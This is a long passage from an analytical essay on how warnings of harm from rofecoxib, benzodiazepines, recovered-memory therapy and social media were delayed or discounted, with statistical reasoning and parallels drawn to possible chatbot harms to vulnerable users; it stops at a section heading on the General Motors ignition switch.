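The FDA approved rofecoxib in 1999. It was one of a new class of painkillers designed to be gentler on the stomach. Its manufacturer, Merck, compared it with an older painkiller, naproxen, in VIGOR, a trial of 8,076 patients with rheumatoid arthritis. *Selective COX-2 Inhibitors* reports that rofecoxib relieved symptoms about as well as naproxen and roughly halved the rate of serious gut damage. But patients taking rofecoxib had four times as many heart attacks as those taking naproxen in the trial's published paper, and five times as many in the FDA's files.

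VIGOR had no placebo group, so the imbalance could mean that rofecoxib caused heart attacks or that naproxen prevented them. The trial report favoured the second explanation, since naproxen reduces blood clotting somewhat, as aspirin does. This was plausible, but it was a poor explanation for such a large difference. If rofecoxib had no effect on heart attacks, naproxen would have to prevent 80% of them to produce a fivefold difference. Researchers later combined 11 observational studies and found that naproxen users had about 14% fewer heart attacks. A reduction of that size would make the rate on rofecoxib only 1.16 times the rate on naproxen (1 ÷ 0.86).

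Mukherjee (2001) reanalysed VIGOR with a wider set of events, including strokes and unstable angina. The risk on rofecoxib was 2.38 times the risk on naproxen, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.39 to 4.00. The lower end of that interval is above 1.16.

### When was the evidence on rofecoxib sufficient?

A cumulative meta-analysis adds trials in the order their results became available and recalculates the combined result each time, so it can show what a regulator would have seen in any given year by adding up the data. *Risk of cardiovascular events and rofecoxib* (2004) applied this method to 18 trials. The trials before VIGOR included 5,193 patients and 16 heart attacks, and showed no sign of a problem. By the end of 2000, the total had reached 20,742 patients and 52 heart attacks, and the relative risk of heart attack was 2.30, with a confidence interval of 1.22 to 4.33. The researchers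 concluded that rofecoxib should have been withdrawn several years earlier.

However, the result depended heavily on comparisons with naproxen, where the relative risk was 2.93. Against a placebo it was 1.04, with a confidence interval of 0.34 to 3.12. There were so few heart attacks in the placebo trials that the results were compatible with anything from a large benefit to a tripling of the risk. The case against rofecoxib in 2000 rested partly on doubts about naproxen's protective effect, and only one of the 11 observational studies had been published by then. Seven had been published by the end of 2002.

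A later analysis avoided this problem by pooling only Merck's placebo-controlled trials, including unpublished ones. HealthDay's *Rofecoxib cardiovascular risk apparent in late 2000* reports that the excess risk reached the usual threshold for statistical significance in June 2001 and was 39% with data up to April 2002. All the researchers had worked as consultants for people suing Merck, which is a reason for caution. Outsiders could not have done this analysis at the time because they didn't have the unpublished data.

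On this evidence, regulators had good reason by the end of 2000 to demand a proper study of heart risk, and by 2002 they had a strong case for withdrawal. Merck withdrew rofecoxib on 30 September 2004, after about 80 million people had taken it. The company acted on evidence from a trial testing whether the drug could prevent growths in the bowel. *A review of the benefits and risks of nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drugs* reports that, among the trial's 2,586 patients, 46 on the drug and 26 on placebo had events caused by blood clots.

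No single doctor could have detected rofecoxib's effect on heart attacks from their own patients. Among older and poorer patients in Tennessee, the heart attack rate was about 12 per 1,000 people a year. If the drug roughly doubled the risk, a doctor with 100 such patients would expect two or three heart attacks a year with it and about one without it. McBride needed only three affected babies to suspect thalidomide because he otherwise almost never saw phocomelia. A psychiatrist who wonders whether chatbots are making patients ill is closer to the Tennessee doctor's position, because psychiatrists already see psychotic crises regularly.

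### The record of 462 withdrawals

Onakpoya and colleagues' study of 462 drugs shows how typical such delays are. The table gives the median length of each interval in years, with the interquartile range in brackets.

| Interval | All 462 drugs | Drugs launched after 1960 |
|---|---|---|
| Launch to first published report of the reaction | 8 (2–20) | 4 (1–10) |
| First report to first withdrawal | 6 (1–15) | 3 (0–8) |
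| Launch to first withdrawal | 18 (6–34) | 10 (3–19) |

The median is the middle delay when all the delays are ordered from shortest to longest. A few extreme cases hardly affect it. Delays of 0, 1, 6, 15 and 56 years have a median of 6 but an average of 15.6. The interquartile range covers the middle half of the delays. A range of 1 to 15 years means that about a quarter of the drugs came off sale within a year of the first report and another quarter took 15 years or more. The medians don't add up (8 and 6 make 14, not 18) because each may come from a different drug.

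Newer drugs tended to get their first report sooner after launch. Onakpoya and colleagues found that drugs with early first reports did not come off the market any faster after those reports. Among drugs launched after 1960, the wait between report and withdrawal did not consistently shrink. They concluded that drugs were leaving the market sooner after launch mainly because the first report came earlier.

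Overall, 71% of withdrawals were based on case reports or evidence of similar strength. This share fell from 85% for drugs launched in the 1950s to 64% for those launched in the 1990s. It was 35% for drugs launched from 2000 to 2008, though that figure covers only 26 withdrawn drugs. Better evidence takes time to collect, which may be one reason earlier reports did not lead to earlier withdrawals.

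### How far can these figures be trusted?

The record of withdrawals ends in 2013, which makes first reports of harm seem to come sooner for newer drugs than they really do. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of all harmful drugs get their first report three years after launch and half after 20, whatever year they were launched. Researchers looking back from 2013 would see both kinds among drugs launched in 1970. They would see only the three-year kind among drugs launched in 2000, because the others would still be on sale and unsuspected.

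So some of the improvement in first reports may not be real. The same bias should also have made the wait from report to withdrawal look shorter for newer drugs, but that wait did not fall consistently after 1960. This makes the lack of progress in acting on reports more believable. However, from 1985 onwards, over 80% of withdrawals came within five years of the first report, compared with just over half in the whole sample, which suggests some progress.

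The sample leaves out drugs that stayed on sale, so the six-year figure doesn't predict how long a patient would wait for a withdrawal after a new report. Fewer than 2% of the new drugs that the FDA approved between 1950 and 2011 came off the market, and many of the others must have had worrying reports too. Some of these stayed on sale because the suspicion was wrong, and others because the benefits outweighed the harm.

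Hindsight also makes the delays look less excusable than they were, because Onakpoya and colleagues searched backwards from the reaction that ended each drug's sale. But counting from the first published report can make a delay look shorter than it was, since a private report may come long before. The researchers assumed that such gaps were too short to matter, but the gap mattered for thalidomide. McBride's letter on birth defects appeared in *The Lancet* on 16 December 1961, when the drug was already off the German and British markets. By calendar year, the delay between publication and withdrawal would be zero, although McBride had warned the distributor in June. Doctors now have official channels for reporting such suspicions. The James Lind Library's *Thalidomide an unanticipated adverse effect* traces several of them, including Britain's Yellow Card scheme, to the thalidomide disaster.

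### Deaths, extremes and borders

Even reported deaths did not always lead to quick withdrawal. In their earlier study of 95 drugs withdrawn because of deaths, Onakpoya and colleagues looked at the 81 launched after 1950. Regulators or manufacturers withdrew 31 of them within a year of the first reported death and 12 in the second year. The remaining 38, or 47%, took more than two years.

The longest intervals are hard to interpret. Ethyl nitrite had been in use for 127 years before anyone reported a death, in 1977. Sweden withdrew the sedative phenobarbital in 1985, 56 years after the first reported death. That 1929 report described a poisoning, however, and many drugs that are dangerous in overdose are useful at normal doses. Drugs that killed through overdose were withdrawn an average of 13 years after the first reported death, compared with four years for drugs that killed at ordinary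 doses.

Countries often disagreed about whether to withdraw a drug. The first recorded death from the painkiller metamizole was in 1952. Norway and Sweden withdrew it in 1974, Sweden brought it back in 1995 and withdrew it again in 1999, and other countries kept it on sale with a changed label. When the diabetes drug troglitazone caused fatal liver damage, Britain withdrew it, while the United States at first asked doctors to monitor patients' livers more closely. At least 16 of the 95 drugs were still on sale somewhere after two or more countries had withdrawn them.

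Some of these differences may be reasonable. A reaction can be more common in one population than another, or a poorer country may lack an affordable alternative. But patients in some places also had less protection. Only 63 of the 462 drugs in the larger study came off sale anywhere in Africa, compared with 309 in Europe, and many African countries had weak systems for monitoring medicines.

The delay also varied with the kind of harm. Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson (2016), in *Post-marketing withdrawal of anti-obesity medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions*, examined 25 weight-loss drugs, many of them related to amphetamine. The median time from first report to withdrawal was six months for drugs that damaged the heart and seven years for drugs that people abused or became dependent on. The median time from launch to first report was also longer for abuse and dependence, at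 15 years compared with five and a half for heart damage.

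## How were warnings treated when the harm was to mood, habits or beliefs?

Weight-loss drugs took longer to come off sale when the harm was dependence than when it was heart damage, perhaps partly because dependence is hard to recognise. Patients who need a drug and patients who are dependent on it both want to keep taking it. Suspected harms from tranquillisers, one kind of psychotherapy and social media were similarly hard to recognise. The suspected harm was to people's feelings, behaviour or memory, every symptom had other common causes, and many of those affected believed they were getting help.

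These cases are the closest precedents for chatbots, but the evidence of harm is much stronger for some than for others. Doctors no longer dispute that tranquillisers can cause dependence. Suggestive therapy has produced some false memories, though nobody knows how many. Researchers still disagree about whether social media harms the average teenager.

### Tranquillisers and the first withdrawal study

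Benzodiazepines are tranquillisers and sleeping pills. The first, chlordiazepoxide, went on sale in 1960 as Librium, and diazepam (Valium) later became more popular. Both were much safer in overdose than the barbiturates that doctors had prescribed before.

A warning came within a year. *Withdrawal Reactions from Chlordiazepoxide ("Librium")* (Hollister, Motzenbecker and Dean, 1961) describes an experiment at a veterans' hospital in California. The researchers gave psychiatric patients very large doses of the drug for several months, then secretly switched 11 of them to a placebo. Ten developed new symptoms, mostly between the fourth and eighth days. Six became depressed, five became agitated or couldn't sleep, and two had seizures.

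The researchers considered whether the original illnesses were coming back. They thought withdrawal was more likely, partly because the symptoms appeared as the drug left the blood. Half of the drug had gone after two days and 90% after a week, which was about when two patients had seizures. One of them had no known history of seizures.

The doses were 8 to 20 times the usual amount, and Hollister and colleagues noted that nobody had yet seen habituation at normal doses. The caveat was fair in 1961, but it let doctors who prescribed normal doses assume that the finding didn't apply to their patients. The lead industry had similarly argued that poisoned factory workers were no guide to the danger for drivers. According to a later review, *Long-term neurological consequences following benzodiazepine exposure*, doctors also overlooked early reports because the new drugs had made death by overdose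 so much less likely.

### How withdrawal passed for anxiety

Suppose a man takes a tranquilliser for anxiety, stops after two years, and is terrified within a week. His doctor concludes that he is still ill and restarts the tablets, and he feels better the same day. The tablets would have relieved the terror just as quickly if it were a withdrawal symptom, so his improvement doesn't show that the doctor was right.

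Ashton (1984), in *Benzodiazepine Withdrawal*, printed one patient's account. A doctor first prescribed Valium for her in 1971, when her toddler was keeping her awake, and she immediately felt much better. Some years later she cut her dose from 15 milligrams to 4. She became too frightened to go out or be left alone, and her husband gave up his job to stay with her. Her doctor advised her not to reduce the dose further because she had chronic anxiety. She eventually remembered a newspaper article about a group for people with tranquilliser problems and telephoned the group.

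One way researchers told withdrawal from the return of an old illness was to compare patients' anxiety after they stopped a drug with its level before they had ever taken it. If the old anxiety had returned, it should have been roughly as strong as before, so a higher level suggested withdrawal. In *Rebound anxiety in anxious patients after abrupt withdrawal of benzodiazepine treatment* (1984), a placebo-controlled trial, patients took a benzodiazepine for only four weeks. Of the 16 who then stopped abruptly, seven became at least 10% more anxious than before treatment, compared with none of the 14 who stopped gradually.

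The kind of symptom and its timing also helped distinguish withdrawal from anxiety. Owen and Tyrer's *Benzodiazepine dependence. A review of the evidence* (1983) pointed to seizures and distorted perception, which ordinary anxiety doesn't explain, and to a withdrawal syndrome that commonly lasted 5 to 15 days. An untreated anxiety disorder would be unlikely to clear up so soon. But short duration isn't a reliable test, because some of Ashton's patients had withdrawal symptoms for months.

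Ashton used a simpler check. She asked what the patients had been like before they took the drugs. Her 12 patients had taken only normal prescribed doses, and several had started for reasons such as backache or ringing in the ears. Only two had a definite psychiatric history. Close relatives of nine of the others described them as having been "normal" and "stable". While taking the drugs, 11 of the 12 had developed agoraphobia, which kept six of them from leaving home alone. Psychiatric treatment for the agoraphobia had failed in five patients, yet it improved markedly once they were off the drugs.

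These patients were not typical. Tyrer (1984) pointed out in *Benzodiazepines on Trial*, published in the same issue of the *British Medical Journal*, that all of them had already tried and failed to stop. In ordinary practice, he wrote, more than half of regular users could stop without any important symptoms. In one of his studies, 22% of patients had withdrawal symptoms when they wrongly believed their dose was falling. He suspected that publicity was leading people to blame withdrawal for any strange sensation. Doctors could therefore also make the opposite mistake of blaming the drug for symptoms caused by a patient's expectations.

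### The 1980 review and its 28 dependent patients

In 1980 the UK's Committee on the Review of Medicines judged that benzodiazepines had a low potential for addiction. Its published assessment gave an estimate that 28 people in the country had been dependent on them between 1960 and 1977.

Haslam, a campaigner who became dependent on prescribed benzodiazepines himself, calls this "total utter nonsense" in *The Iatrogenic Tranquilliser Scandal* ("iatrogenic" means caused by medical treatment). He objects that doctors in England and Wales wrote more than 300 million prescriptions for the drugs in that period. Many were repeats, but even if every patient had received 100 prescriptions, there would have been three million patients, and 28 cases would be fewer than one in 100,000. That rate is impossible to reconcile with Tyrer's observation that more than half of regular users could stop easily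 but the rest could not.

The number was so low partly because doctors took dependence to mean craving the drug, seeking it out and continually raising the dose. Tyrer agreed that this kind of dependence was rare and cited a calculation of one case in every five million patient-months. A woman who took the same three tablets a day for ten years and fell ill whenever she stopped would not have counted. The number also depended on doctors noticing the problem, and a doctor who mistook withdrawal for anxiety would not have recorded a case. The same campaigner adds in a Mad in America post, *Benzo Drugs, UK Fudge, Cover Up and Consequences*, that the review cited only two pieces of evidence, a press release and a book by a doctor.

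Yet much of the committee's advice was sound. Concerned about withdrawal symptoms, it recommended short courses and gradual tapering. It also found little convincing evidence that the drugs still worked against anxiety after four months. A doctor who followed the advice would have protected patients fairly well, regardless of how they interpreted the number 28.

Malcolm Lader, a British psychiatrist, was among the first to warn widely that low doses could cause dependence, according to *Beyond Prescriptions Monitoring Programs*. Patients formed self-help groups, and by 1985 the government was funding some of them. Hansard (1985), the record of Parliament, lists a grant of £89,183 to one called Tranx. By 1992 about 14,000 patients were suing the manufacturers for failing to warn doctors, but their claims never reached a full trial.

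Official advice became much firmer in January 1988. In *Benzodiazepines, Dependence and Withdrawal Symptoms* (1988), the Committee on Safety of Medicines told doctors to use the drugs only for severe anxiety or severe insomnia, and for no longer than four weeks. The committee accepted that withdrawal could follow short courses at normal doses and could be hard to distinguish from the original illness.

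According to *Beyond Prescriptions Monitoring Programs*, the new limits had little impact. Haslam put the number of long-term users in England at nearly a million in 2018. *Pharmacological principles for safe benzodiazepine and Z-drug dose reduction* dates the first restrictions in the United States to 1975. But according to FDA's *Benzodiazepine Drug Class*, dependence and withdrawal were added to the boxed warning, the most prominent kind on an American medicine, only in September 2020. That was 59 years after Hollister's study. In January 2026 the British regulator, the MHRA, announced that packets would carry a warning about addiction, dependence and withdrawal.

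### Memories recovered in therapy

In the 1980s and 1990s, some therapists came to believe that depression, eating disorders and other problems often resulted from childhood sexual abuse that the patient had repressed, or pushed out of consciousness. They tried to bring the memories back with hypnosis, dream interpretation and guided imagination. *The Courage to Heal*, a popular self-help book from 1988, told readers that if they felt they had been abused but couldn't remember it, they probably had been.

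Therapists had a good reason to believe their patients, because child sexual abuse is common and adults had long dismissed children who reported it. But suggesting to a patient that she may have forgotten abuse is different from believing what she remembers.

A false memory can develop gradually. For example, a therapist suggests that abuse might explain a woman's depression and asks her to imagine what could have happened. The scene is vague at first, but by the third session it feels familiar, and she can no longer tell whether she is remembering her childhood or the previous session. The therapist praises her courage and interprets her doubts as denial. She looks back on an ordinary childhood and finds details that seem to fit. *In a UK sample, EMDR and other trauma therapists indicate beliefs* cites a proposed eleven-point path to false memory that includes a culture in which people link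 psychological problems with repressed abuse, a therapist who supports that belief, and techniques meant to recover the missing memories.

Records of what a therapist said are rare, but one was available in an Italian criminal case. Otgaar, Curci and colleagues (2022), in *A court ruled case on therapy‐induced false memories*, analysed excerpts from the therapy of a girl who at first had no memory of abuse. Over many sessions, the therapist asked highly suggestive questions implying that her father had abused her. She gradually began to remember abuse and named him as the abuser. The court ruled that the therapist had implanted the memories. The case shows that a therapist can implant false memories, but not how often this happens.

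Families were among the first to object. In 1992, American parents who had been accused of abuse founded the False Memory Syndrome Foundation with their supporters, and a British society followed. Their denials were weak evidence in any single case, because a guilty parent would have said the same thing. One father, Gary Ramona, sued his daughter's therapists, and in 1994 a California jury awarded him about $500,000.

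Memory researchers could test by experiment whether false memories can be implanted. Loftus and Pickrell (1995), in *The Formation of False Memories*, gave 24 people short accounts of childhood events supplied by relatives, along with an invented one about getting lost in a shopping centre. Six of the 24 came to remember the invented event fully or in part. Defenders of recovered memories replied that getting lost, unlike abuse by a parent, is a common childhood experience, so a therapist might find a false memory of abuse much harder to implant. Researchers couldn't answer this objection by experiment, because no ethics board would allow them to implant memories of abuse.

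Some patients, known as retractors, later withdrew their accusations. *The recovery and retraction of memories of abuse*, a review of research on retractors, concludes from their accounts that therapy played a vital role in producing memories that may have been false. Some changed their minds after somebody told them that the events were fabricated, and others after finding outside evidence. But retractors include only people who changed their minds, so their accounts can't show what proportion of recovered memories are false. Some may also have retracted a true memory under pressure from their families.

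### What professional bodies accepted

The American Medical Association warned in 1985 that hypnosis could produce false memories. In 1994 it said that recovered memories of childhood abuse were of uncertain authenticity and needed outside verification. In 1996, an American Psychological Association working group of clinicians and memory researchers agreed that people can remember abuse after forgetting it for a long time. The group also agreed that people can form convincing memories of abuse that never happened, but not on how common either was. Britain's Royal College of Psychiatrists went further in 1997 and advised its members not to use memory recovery techniques.

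The central dispute is still about repression. *Recovered memories of trauma as a special (or not so special) form* argues that ordinary memory processes can explain at least some cases. A man may not think about an event for twenty years until a smell or a street reminds him of it, and this doesn't require any special mechanism for hiding the memory.

Memories of abuse recovered in therapy seem to be corroborated less often than those recovered elsewhere. Geraerts and colleagues (2007), in *The Reality of Recovered Memories*, looked for outside support, such as another person abused by the same individual. They found it for 45% of people who had always remembered their abuse, 37% of those who had unexpectedly remembered it outside therapy, and none of the 16 who had recovered their memories in therapy. Missing corroboration doesn't prove a memory false, and 16 is a small group, but the result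 suggests that people should be much more cautious about memories from suggestive therapy than about those that come back spontaneously.

Some therapists have also continued to try to recover memories. *In a UK sample* cites a survey of about 90 therapists, 48% of whom had used a hypnotic technique for this purpose. Only around 5% doubted that such memories were authentic. Because a technique of this kind consisted of a conversation, no regulator could withdraw it from sale, though professional advice could discourage its use.

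### What social media companies found

In 2011 the American Academy of Pediatrics warned of "Facebook depression" in teenagers who spent a lot of time on social media. For *Facebook Use Predicts Declines in Subjective Well-Being in Young Adults* (2013), Kross and colleagues texted 82 people five times a day for two weeks. The more someone had used Facebook between two messages, the worse they felt at the second.

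The companies were doing their own research. In September 2021 the *Wall Street Journal* published internal documents that Frances Haugen, a former product manager at Facebook (now Meta), had copied before leaving. According to a 2019 slide, Instagram made body image problems worse for one in three teenage girls. The company had not published this research, and earlier in 2021 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had told Congress that using social apps to connect with people could benefit mental health.

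Facebook replied that the newspaper had misread the research. The "one in three" referred to girls who already had problems with body image, a much smaller group than all teenage girls. The slide also covered 12 problems, including loneliness and anxiety. For 11 of them, more of the affected girls said Instagram made the problem better than said it made it worse. These corrections were reasonable, but the reassuring answers were no more reliable than the worrying ones, because they all came from girls guessing how they would have felt without Instagram.

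In November 2025 a US court unsealed a filing by school districts and others suing Meta. It described a 2020 Meta experiment in which people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and comparing themselves with others. The plaintiffs alleged that Meta then ended the project and withheld the result. Meta said it had stopped because the method was flawed. The participants knew they had given up Facebook, so some may have felt better because they expected to, much like Tyrer's patients who had symptoms when they only thought their dose was falling. Researchers could have addressed that problem in a second study. The filing was also one side's selection from many documents.

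### The verdicts of 2026

A 20-year-old Californian known as KGM brought the first of thousands of similar lawsuits to reach a jury. Michigan Public's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million* (2026) reports that she started using YouTube at six and Instagram at 11. Her lawyers showed the jury internal documents in which Zuckerberg and other executives discussed how to attract children and teenagers and keep them on the platform. The companies answered that nobody could blame their services for complex mental health problems.

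On 25 March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in a suit alleging that they had failed to warn users of the risks. The jury deliberated for more than 40 hours and decided by majority, according to Newsday (2026). Law360's *Jury Returns Verdict Of $6M In ‘Addiction’ Trial Against Meta, YouTube* (2026) reports $3 million in compensatory damages, plus punitive damages of $2.1 million against Meta and $900,000 against YouTube. A judge later refused to overturn the verdict, and ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026) reported Meta's appeal in July.

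The day before that verdict, a New Mexico jury imposed a $375 million penalty on Meta. Good Morning America (2026) reported that the state had accused the company of knowingly harming children's mental health and concealing information about child sexual exploitation. In October, a New Mexico judge ordered Meta to pay $25 billion, but that penalty concerned users' privacy and hate speech rather than teenagers' well-being.

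Thousands of other lawsuits were still pending in late October, though several selected for trial had ended without a verdict. In August Meta agreed to pay $17 billion and strengthen protections for children to settle claims by 47 states, according to PBS News' *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026). A second Los Angeles trial was due to test the claims of two more teenagers. YouTube and TikTok settled with both teenagers first, and Meta followed around the start of jury selection, according to Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression* (2026). Snap, the last remaining company, then settled too.

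A jury in a civil case decides whether a company's negligence probably contributed to one person's harm. The verdict in KGM's case therefore doesn't show whether the average teenager is affected, and a loss would not have ruled out slight harm to millions. The settlements are even weaker evidence about health effects, since a company may settle to avoid the risk and publicity of a trial. But the litigation has produced evidence of what companies knew and discussed, which outsiders could not otherwise have seen.

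### The case for small average effects

Orben and Przybylski (2019), in *The association between adolescent well-being and digital technology use*, analysed surveys of 355,358 adolescents in Britain and the United States. Use of digital technology accounted for at most 0.4% of the variation in their well-being. Even that weak link might not be an effect of technology, because unhappiness may lead teenagers to spend more time on their phones.

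The psychologists Jonathan Haidt and Jean Twenge object that such analyses mix social media with television and games, and girls with boys. They report stronger links for girls who use social media heavily. This addresses the objection that the links are small, but they are still correlations and don't show that social media causes the harm.

Experiments on adults have also found modest effects. Allcott and colleagues (2020), in *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, paid people to deactivate Facebook for four weeks. Their average well-being rose by 0.09 standard deviations.

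A small average can conceal serious harm to a few people. If social media lowered the well-being of 50 pupils in a school of 1,000 by a full standard deviation and didn't affect the rest, the average would fall by only 0.05 standard deviations. It would fall by the same amount if every pupil's well-being dropped by 0.05 standard deviations, which none of them would notice. Researchers can distinguish these two cases only by measuring individuals over time.

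For *The effect of social media on well-being differs from adolescent to adolescent*, Beyens and colleagues (2020) questioned 63 adolescents several times a day for a week. After scrolling through social media, 46% tended to feel better, 44% felt no different and 10% felt worse. Ten per cent of 63 is only about six people, so the exact share is very uncertain, and the study measured passing moods rather than illness. Still, the results are a reason to take both sides seriously, because the sceptics may be right about the average effect while the worried parents are right about their own children.

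Official bodies have not agreed either. In 2023 the US Surgeon General warned that there were ample signs that social media posed a serious risk to young people, and not enough evidence to call it safe. The same year, a committee of the US National Academies concluded that the research did not show that social media changed adolescents' health at the population level.

### The four dates

Only the tranquillisers have a clear date of official acceptance, though that date is debatable because the 1980 review had already acknowledged withdrawal symptoms. Using 1980 instead would shorten the recognition lag to 19 years.

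| | Benzodiazepines (Britain) | Recovered-memory therapy (United States and Britain) | Social media and teenagers (United States) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First documented signal | 1961: Hollister's study, published abroad | 1985: American Medical Association warns about memories from hypnosis | 2011: paediatricians warn of "Facebook depression" |
| First systematic study | 1961 at high doses; from 1978 at normal doses | 1995: Loftus and Pickrell's experiment | 2013: Kross's study, of young adults |
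| Official acceptance | 1988: Committee on Safety of Medicines | 1994–97: professional bodies accept the risk but not its scale | None; official bodies disagreed in 2023 |
| First effective action | Uncertain; the 1988 limits had little impact | Cannot be fixed; nobody counted the patients | Unknown; nobody has yet shown that Meta's 2026 changes work |
| Recognition lag | 27 years | 9 to 12 years | Open after 15 years |
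| Action lag | At least 27 years | Cannot be calculated | Cannot be calculated |

### Satisfied users, a harmed minority and worried relatives

Many people in all three cases would have given the product a good review. Ashton's patient felt relaxed and content for three years on Valium. Patients in recovered-memory therapy had someone who listened and offered an explanation for their unhappiness. Most of the adolescents Beyens studied felt better or no different after scrolling. Much of this satisfaction was justified, but it was a poor guide to harm. With tranquillisers, it could even be a symptom of dependence, because patients whose withdrawal was relieved by the next tablet could think the drug was working.

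The serious harm also seems to have fallen on a minority, which made it easy to overestimate or underestimate. Ashton saw only people who had failed to stop, so withdrawal looked almost universal in her clinic. A family doctor whose patients mostly stopped without trouble could think it hardly existed. The early reports about chatbots come largely from people in crisis, while most users have no such experience, so the harm could again be overestimated or underestimated.

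Relatives often noticed a change before any official did, but they weren't always first. Hollister's team found withdrawal symptoms by looking for them, and some tranquilliser patients recognised their own problem from the newspapers. Relatives could also be wrong or have something to hide, as an accused parent might. A bereaved parent may want a single cause for a death that had several. But relatives usually know what someone was like before the first prescription, therapy session or online account, and a doctor who meets the patient years later does not. The patient may not be a reliable judge of what she was like either, particularly if the treatment has changed how she remembers her past.

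## Why were the warnings discounted?

Early warnings were usually easy to explain away. The tranquilliser patient had been anxious before treatment, and the poisoned lead workers had handled the additive in concentrated form. Anyone could visit an asbestos factory and meet healthy men who had worked there for years. People gave similar explanations for very different hazards. Some explanations rested on faulty reasoning from the evidence, and others on misjudgements of the people who brought it. Organisations also lost warnings through the way they sorted and passed on information.

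Money also explains part of the delay. The European Environment Agency thought that, in its first fourteen cases, a lack of political will had mattered even more than a lack of trusted information. *More or less precaution?*, a later chapter from the agency, cites a finding that in virtually every case companies believed they would profit by carrying on. But a company that wants to keep selling still needs an argument for doing so, and scientists had often supplied one in good faith.

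### No evidence of harm

A small study may find no statistically significant effect simply because it is small. Researchers often call such a result "negative", and officials then take it to mean that there is no risk. Grandjean argues in *Science for precautionary decision-making* that such a result often means "no information", and that readers should ask how large an effect the study could have missed. The upper end of the confidence interval shows this. The early placebo trials of rofecoxib found almost no difference in heart attacks, but their results were compatible with a tripled risk.

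When a study finds no cases at all, a shortcut called the rule of three gives this upper limit. Suppose 10,000 people test a chatbot and none of them comes to harm. If the true risk for each person is p, the chance that all 10,000 escape is (1 − p)^10,000, which is very close to e^(−10,000p). By the usual 95% standard, the highest risk still compatible with the result is the one that would produce a clean test 5% of the time:

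e^(−10,000p) = 0.05

10,000p = ln 20 ≈ 3

p ≈ 3 in 10,000

If none of a large number of testers n is harmed, the upper limit on the risk is about 3/n. With 10,000 testers, that is 3 in 10,000, or 270,000 people if the chatbot has 900 million users, though the true number could be zero. If the risk were 1 in 10,000, the test would still find nothing 37% of the time, even though 90,000 users would be harmed. To lower the limit to one in a million, the company would need three million unharmed testers.

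The rule assumes that the testers resemble the users, that the harm appears during the test and that someone recognises it. It also works only for harms that almost never occur otherwise, which isn't true of psychiatric crises. If seven of the 10,000 testers would have had a crisis anyway and the chatbot caused three more, the company would see ten. Chance alone would produce ten or more about one time in six.

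Ordinary scientific standards also make missed hazards more likely than false alarms. Researchers typically accept a 5% chance of reporting an effect that isn't there and a 20% chance of missing a real effect of the expected size. Many studies are much more likely than that to miss a real effect. Grandjean cites an analysis of wildlife monitoring that found surveys would have missed 55% of precipitous declines in polar bears.

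### The wrong group and the average user

The people who are easiest to study are often a poor guide to a hazard. Robert Kehoe compared lead workers with colleagues who breathed the same air, and Edward Merewether examined asbestos workers who were still well enough to be at work. Grandjean also lists the mistake of assuming that a substance is safe for the public because adult male workers seem unharmed, when children and the elderly may be more vulnerable. A chatbot company that relies on paid testers could make this mistake, because testers know they are testing a product and stop when their shift ends, while a lonely user may talk to the chatbot until four in the morning.

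Even a study of the right group can hide harm if it reports only the average, which can improve while some people get much worse. If 900 of 1,000 users gain one point on a mood scale, 50 lose ten points and 50 don't change, the average rises by 0.4 points. The company could truthfully report that its product improves mood, although one user in twenty is much worse off.

The argument that the victim's earlier condition caused the harm is harder to answer, because the condition is usually real. Many patients in tranquilliser withdrawal had been anxious before, so their doctors saw only anxiety. But an existing illness doesn't rule out an outside cause. A man with bipolar disorder might become manic after three weeks of talking to a chatbot through the night. His disorder would help explain why he fell ill and his neighbour didn't, but not why he fell ill that month. The conversations could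 be a cause of the mania or an early symptom of it.

Dismissing a case because the person was already ill, without investigating further, leaves the people most likely to be vulnerable out of the count. Researchers could investigate whether prior illness explains such cases by following people with the same disorder who do and don't use chatbots heavily, and recording whether the heavy use or the symptoms came first. Critics of Needleman's lead studies similarly suggested that poverty explained the children's lower scores, which was a fair objection because researchers could measure poverty and check.

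### Who brought the warning

The first warnings often came from people with little authority. Grandjean names factory inspectors, workers, anglers and beekeepers as well as doctors. They saw the hazard every day but usually couldn't give the rate or mechanism that experts ask for. An expert who rejects their explanation may also reject their observation. The asbestos worker who said that everyone else in his carding room had died could have been right about the deaths even if he was wrong about the cause.

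Scientists sometimes distrust their own observations when other data disagree. Joe Farman's simple instruments showed a hole in the ozone layer, but satellite data did not. According to Grandjean, Farman observed the hole three times before he felt confident enough to report it. In April 2025, OpenAI trusted its measurements over the impressions of some testers and released a ChatGPT update that they had said felt slightly off.

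Attacks on researchers such as Needleman can also silence other scientists, who may choose a safer subject or soften their conclusions. Grandjean describes how scientists protect themselves with words like "maybe" and "perhaps", and admits in a footnote that he does too. Other scientists read these words as normal caution, but the public may conclude that nobody has found anything, and a company can quote the caveats without the findings.

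Relying on the producer's research is a problem even when nobody falsifies a result, because whoever pays can choose the question. For forty years the lead industry paid for studies of whether lead workers were worse off than their colleagues, while hardly anyone asked whether the whole population was carrying too much lead. Public funding can leave similar gaps. The European Environment Agency reports that over two decades the EU spent only about 3% of a €28.5 billion research budget for nanotechnology, biotechnology and information technology on studying their possible hazards.

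Independent scientists don't necessarily fill these gaps. Grandjean and his colleagues searched 78 journals for the years 2000 to 2009 and found 8,926 links to articles on lead. For thirteen chemicals that the US Environmental Protection Agency considered a high priority for research, they found 352 links in total, with none for five of them. Laboratories already owned instruments for measuring metals, young researchers needed quick publications, and funders preferred projects with predictable results. Grandjean, who has published many papers on lead and mercury, includes himself in the criticism.

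### Barry Turner's incubation period

The sociologist Barry Turner studied official inquiries into disasters to find out what had gone wrong in the years beforehand. In *Man-Made Disasters* (1978), he argued that disasters usually have an incubation period, when warning events build up but people overlook or misunderstand them because the events conflict with accepted beliefs about what is dangerous.

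In Turner's account, an organisation begins with beliefs about danger and rules based on them. When something happens that the rules don't cover, staff treat it as a problem they already recognise. Related reports may go to different departments, so each looks minor. When outsiders complain, the organisation assumes it knows its own business better. Familiar problems can also act as decoys, absorbing everyone's attention while a worse one develops. This continues until an event is too serious to explain away. At Aberfan in Wales, local people had raised fears about a heap of colliery waste years before it slid onto a school in 1966 and killed 144 people.

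### The General Motors ignition switch

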